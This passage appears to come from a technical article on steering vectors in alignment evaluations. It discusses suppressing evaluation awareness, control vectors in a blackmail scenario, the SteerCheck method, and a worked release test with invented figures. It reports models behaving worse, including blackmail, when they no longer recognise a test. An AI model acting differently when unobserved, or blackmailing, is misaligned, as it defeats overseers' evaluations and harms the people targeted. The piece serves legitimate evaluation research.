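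Evaluation awareness may also involve more than one kind of reasoning. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates reasoning such as "the user is testing my ability to follow instructions" from "the user is testing my boundaries". In Qwen3-32B, compliance was 24 to 46 points higher with the first kind than with the second. Suppressing the first kind might make a model refuse more, and suppressing the second might make it refuse less, so a vector that suppresses both could increase refusals in some scenarios and reduce them in others.

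The effect can also depend on the scenario. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes a vector that contrasts automated graders with human ones. Steering towards automated grading made a model more misaligned in scenarios about murder and corporate espionage, but slightly better behaved in one about blackmail. Averaging over the three scenarios would mix effects of opposite sign.

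Counting how often a model mentions being tested does not reliably show whether the steering worked. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no such mentions in most of the open models it surveyed, and points out that a model may detect a test and act on that without mentioning it.

### What a control vector can show

Researchers often compare a steering vector with a random or unrelated control vector. If the control does little, they attribute the steering vector's effect to the intended concept. The UK AI Security Institute made this comparison while replicating Anthropic's method on GLM-5, an open model, in a scenario designed to elicit blackmail. One control vector, made from two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf, changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector meant to suppress evaluation awareness. These results come from an AI-generated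 news summary by Smith, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*.

The book vector did more than add noise. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to none, and the model often said it was in an evaluation. The effects of some vectors also changed direction as the strength increased. The team still thought Anthropic's experiments had probably revealed real differences between tested and untested behaviour, but wanted more evidence before anyone relied on them.

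Such a result does not prove that the awareness vector works by accident, because the two vectors might overlap, which would make the book vector a poor control. Overlap is plausible because the book vector changed what the model said about evaluations. A control is informative only if the researcher knows how strongly it disturbs the model and how similar it is to the vector under test.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured both. They scaled every direction to change the model's predictions on neutral prompts by the same amount, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. Matching the vectors' lengths alone would not have made the comparison fair, because vectors of equal length can differ greatly in how much they disturb a model.

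They then compared a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B with 320 directions of each of three kinds. The first kind was completely random, and the second was random within the eight main directions of variation in the activations. For the third, they took the differences dᵢ that make up the original vector and gave each one a random sign before averaging:

v = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ, where each εᵢ is 1 or −1 with equal probability

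The original vector raised the score for the wanted answer by 4.23 on average.

| Comparison directions | 95th percentile of their effects | Stronger than the original | Cosine with the original of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random within the main directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Random signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

Even completely random directions had about a quarter of the original effect on average, so a comparison with no steering at all would give the concept too much credit. The random signs look like the strictest control, since they use the same data and the same method. But a quarter of those directions were fairly similar to the original vector, and all four that beat it had a cosine above 0.8. The original was in part competing with copies of itself. Using more example pairs doesn't automatically fix this. The spread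 of the cosines is roughly

A = √(average of (dᵢ · u)²) / √(average of |dᵢ|²)

where u is the original vector scaled to length 1, and the number of pairs does not appear in it. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing A and the cosines alongside any such comparison, which takes no further runs of the model.

Their study also shows that a vector with a large positive average effect can move some inputs the wrong way. The seventh-worst change among the 128 test inputs was −1.5, so for at least seven inputs the vector cut the odds of the wanted answer to less than a quarter of their previous value.

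Another test presented 64 facts twice, once with a user who had the fact wrong and once with a user who had it right. It scored two models in two ways, which gave four results. All four improved when the user was wrong, but three got worse when the user was right, which suggests that the vector made the model contradict people instead of making it more accurate. Finding this out doesn't require a control vector, only test inputs for which the right direction of change differs.

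How much a control matters depends on the claim. A refusal vector's defiers count against it regardless of what a random vector would have done. But an auditor who says that a model behaves worse once it no longer recognises a test is claiming that the loss of recognition causes the worse behaviour, and a good control is essential to support that.

### A release test from start to finish

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants to release a steering vector that makes a chatbot refuse more harmful requests. The service uses greedy decoding and software that gives the same result at every batch size, so each request has one outcome with steering and one without.

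The developer first fixes the vector, layer and strength, and people label the test requests. The target behaviour is a refusal for harmful requests and a helpful answer for harmless ones. Harmful requests form two groups, plain and disguised, because a vector that works on plain requests may fail on disguised ones. Steering must raise the refusal rate by at least 3 percentage points in each harmful group. Defiers may make up at most 1% of each harmful group and 2% of the harmless requests.

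The developer also decides how bad a defier is. Let c be the share of compliers, d the share of defiers, and w the number of compliers needed to make up for one defier. The balance is

c − wd = a − (w − 1)d

where a is the average effect, c − d. If w is 1, the balance is just the average effect, so anyone who judges a vector by its average has already decided that a defier is no worse than a complier is good. For a larger w, the balance is positive only if

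d < a / (w − 1)

The developer chooses w = 5 for harmful requests and requires a positive balance in both harmful groups, even at the upper limit for d.

This choice needs a reason. A developer worried that some requests are more dangerous than others can compute an average weighted by each request's danger, without counting defiers. A w above 1 makes sense when the developer thinks causing a harmful answer is worse than failing to prevent one. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki showed that such a preference can be coherent, but it is still a value judgement, and people who disagree about w can reach different decisions from the same data.

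For each group, the developer draws 2,000 requests at random from recent traffic. The sample excludes anything used to build or tune the vector and includes only one request from each set of near-duplicates. The developer runs each request twice with steering and twice without, at different batch sizes. The repeats agree in every case, so random variation can't explain any reversals.

A language model judge labels the replies. People who don't know which reply came from the steered model then read every pair the judge labelled as a defier, plus a random 1,000 of the other pairs in each group. The counts of compliers and of the target behaviour in the table are corrected for the judge's errors.

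| | Plain harmful | Disguised harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour, unsteered | 1,700 | 1,000 | 1,960 |
| Target behaviour, steered | 1,898 | 1,100 | 1,952 |
| Average effect (points) | +9.9 | +5.0 | −0.4 |
| Compliers | 200 | 160 | 8 |
| Defiers according to the judge | 21 | 83 | 38 |
| Defiers that people confirmed | 2 | 60 | 16 |
| Missed defiers among 1,000 other pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
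| **Estimated defier rate** | **0.1%** | **3.0%** | **0.8%** |
| **95% upper limit** | **0.73%** | **4.2%** | **1.7%** |
| Highest rate allowed | 1% | 1% | 2% |

The upper limit is the sum of two limits, each at 97.5% confidence so that both hold together at 95%. For plain requests, two confirmed defiers among 2,000 give a limit of 0.36%. People reread 1,000 of the other pairs and found no defiers that the judge had missed, which gives a limit of 0.37% for missed defiers and a total of 0.73%. The number of pairs reread therefore matters as much as the number of requests. If people had reread only 300, the limit for missed defiers alone would have been 1.2%, and no vector could have passed. The limits need no further correction for testing three groups, because the vector has to pass in all of them.

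The vector easily passes the test of its average effect. Refusals rise by far more than 3 points in both harmful groups, and McNemar's test is highly significant even for disguised requests, with a statistic of about 45. An A/B test would therefore show no problem in either harmful group.

But the vector exceeds the developer's 1% limit on defiers. In the disguised group, the 60 confirmed cases alone show with 97.5% confidence that the defier rate is above 2.3%. With each defier counted as five compliers, the balance in that group is 8 − 5 × 3, or −7 points. For plain requests, the balance is still about 6 points at the upper limit for the defier rate. The balance in the disguised group would be positive if the developer counted a defier as less than about 2.7 compliers, but the vector would still exceed the 1% limit.

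Pooling the groups would have hidden the problem. If nine in ten harmful requests are plain, only 0.39% of all harmful requests are defiers, well under 1%. The overall balance is positive and would stay positive until about 58% of harmful requests were disguised. The rule sets a limit for each group because people who want harmful answers choose how to ask, and they may switch to whatever wording works. A developer who was sure that the mix would stay the same could reasonably argue for release.

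The harmless group passes, but its 2% limit may be too generous. When most requests are harmless, even a small percentage of them can outnumber the drop in harmful requests answered. Suppose 99% of a million requests are harmless. With steering, the model would refuse about 7,900 harmless requests that it used to answer, and answer about 4,000 that it used to refuse. It would answer about 940 fewer harmful requests.

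The developer also tests the disguised requests with ten random directions that match the vector in their effect on neutral prompts. On average, each reverses 9 of the 2,000, compared with 60 for the vector. Most of the defiers therefore seem to come from the vector's particular direction, so it may be worth rebuilding the vector with disguised requests among the examples. This doesn't change the decision not to release the present version.

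A system that refuses whenever either the steered or the unsteered model refuses could have no defiers in either harmful group, and would refuse 1,160 disguised requests instead of 1,100. The 16 harmless defiers would remain, and the 8 harmless requests that the model answered only with steering would be refused again. If the developer instead rebuilds the vector or lowers its strength, the new version needs its own test on fresh requests.
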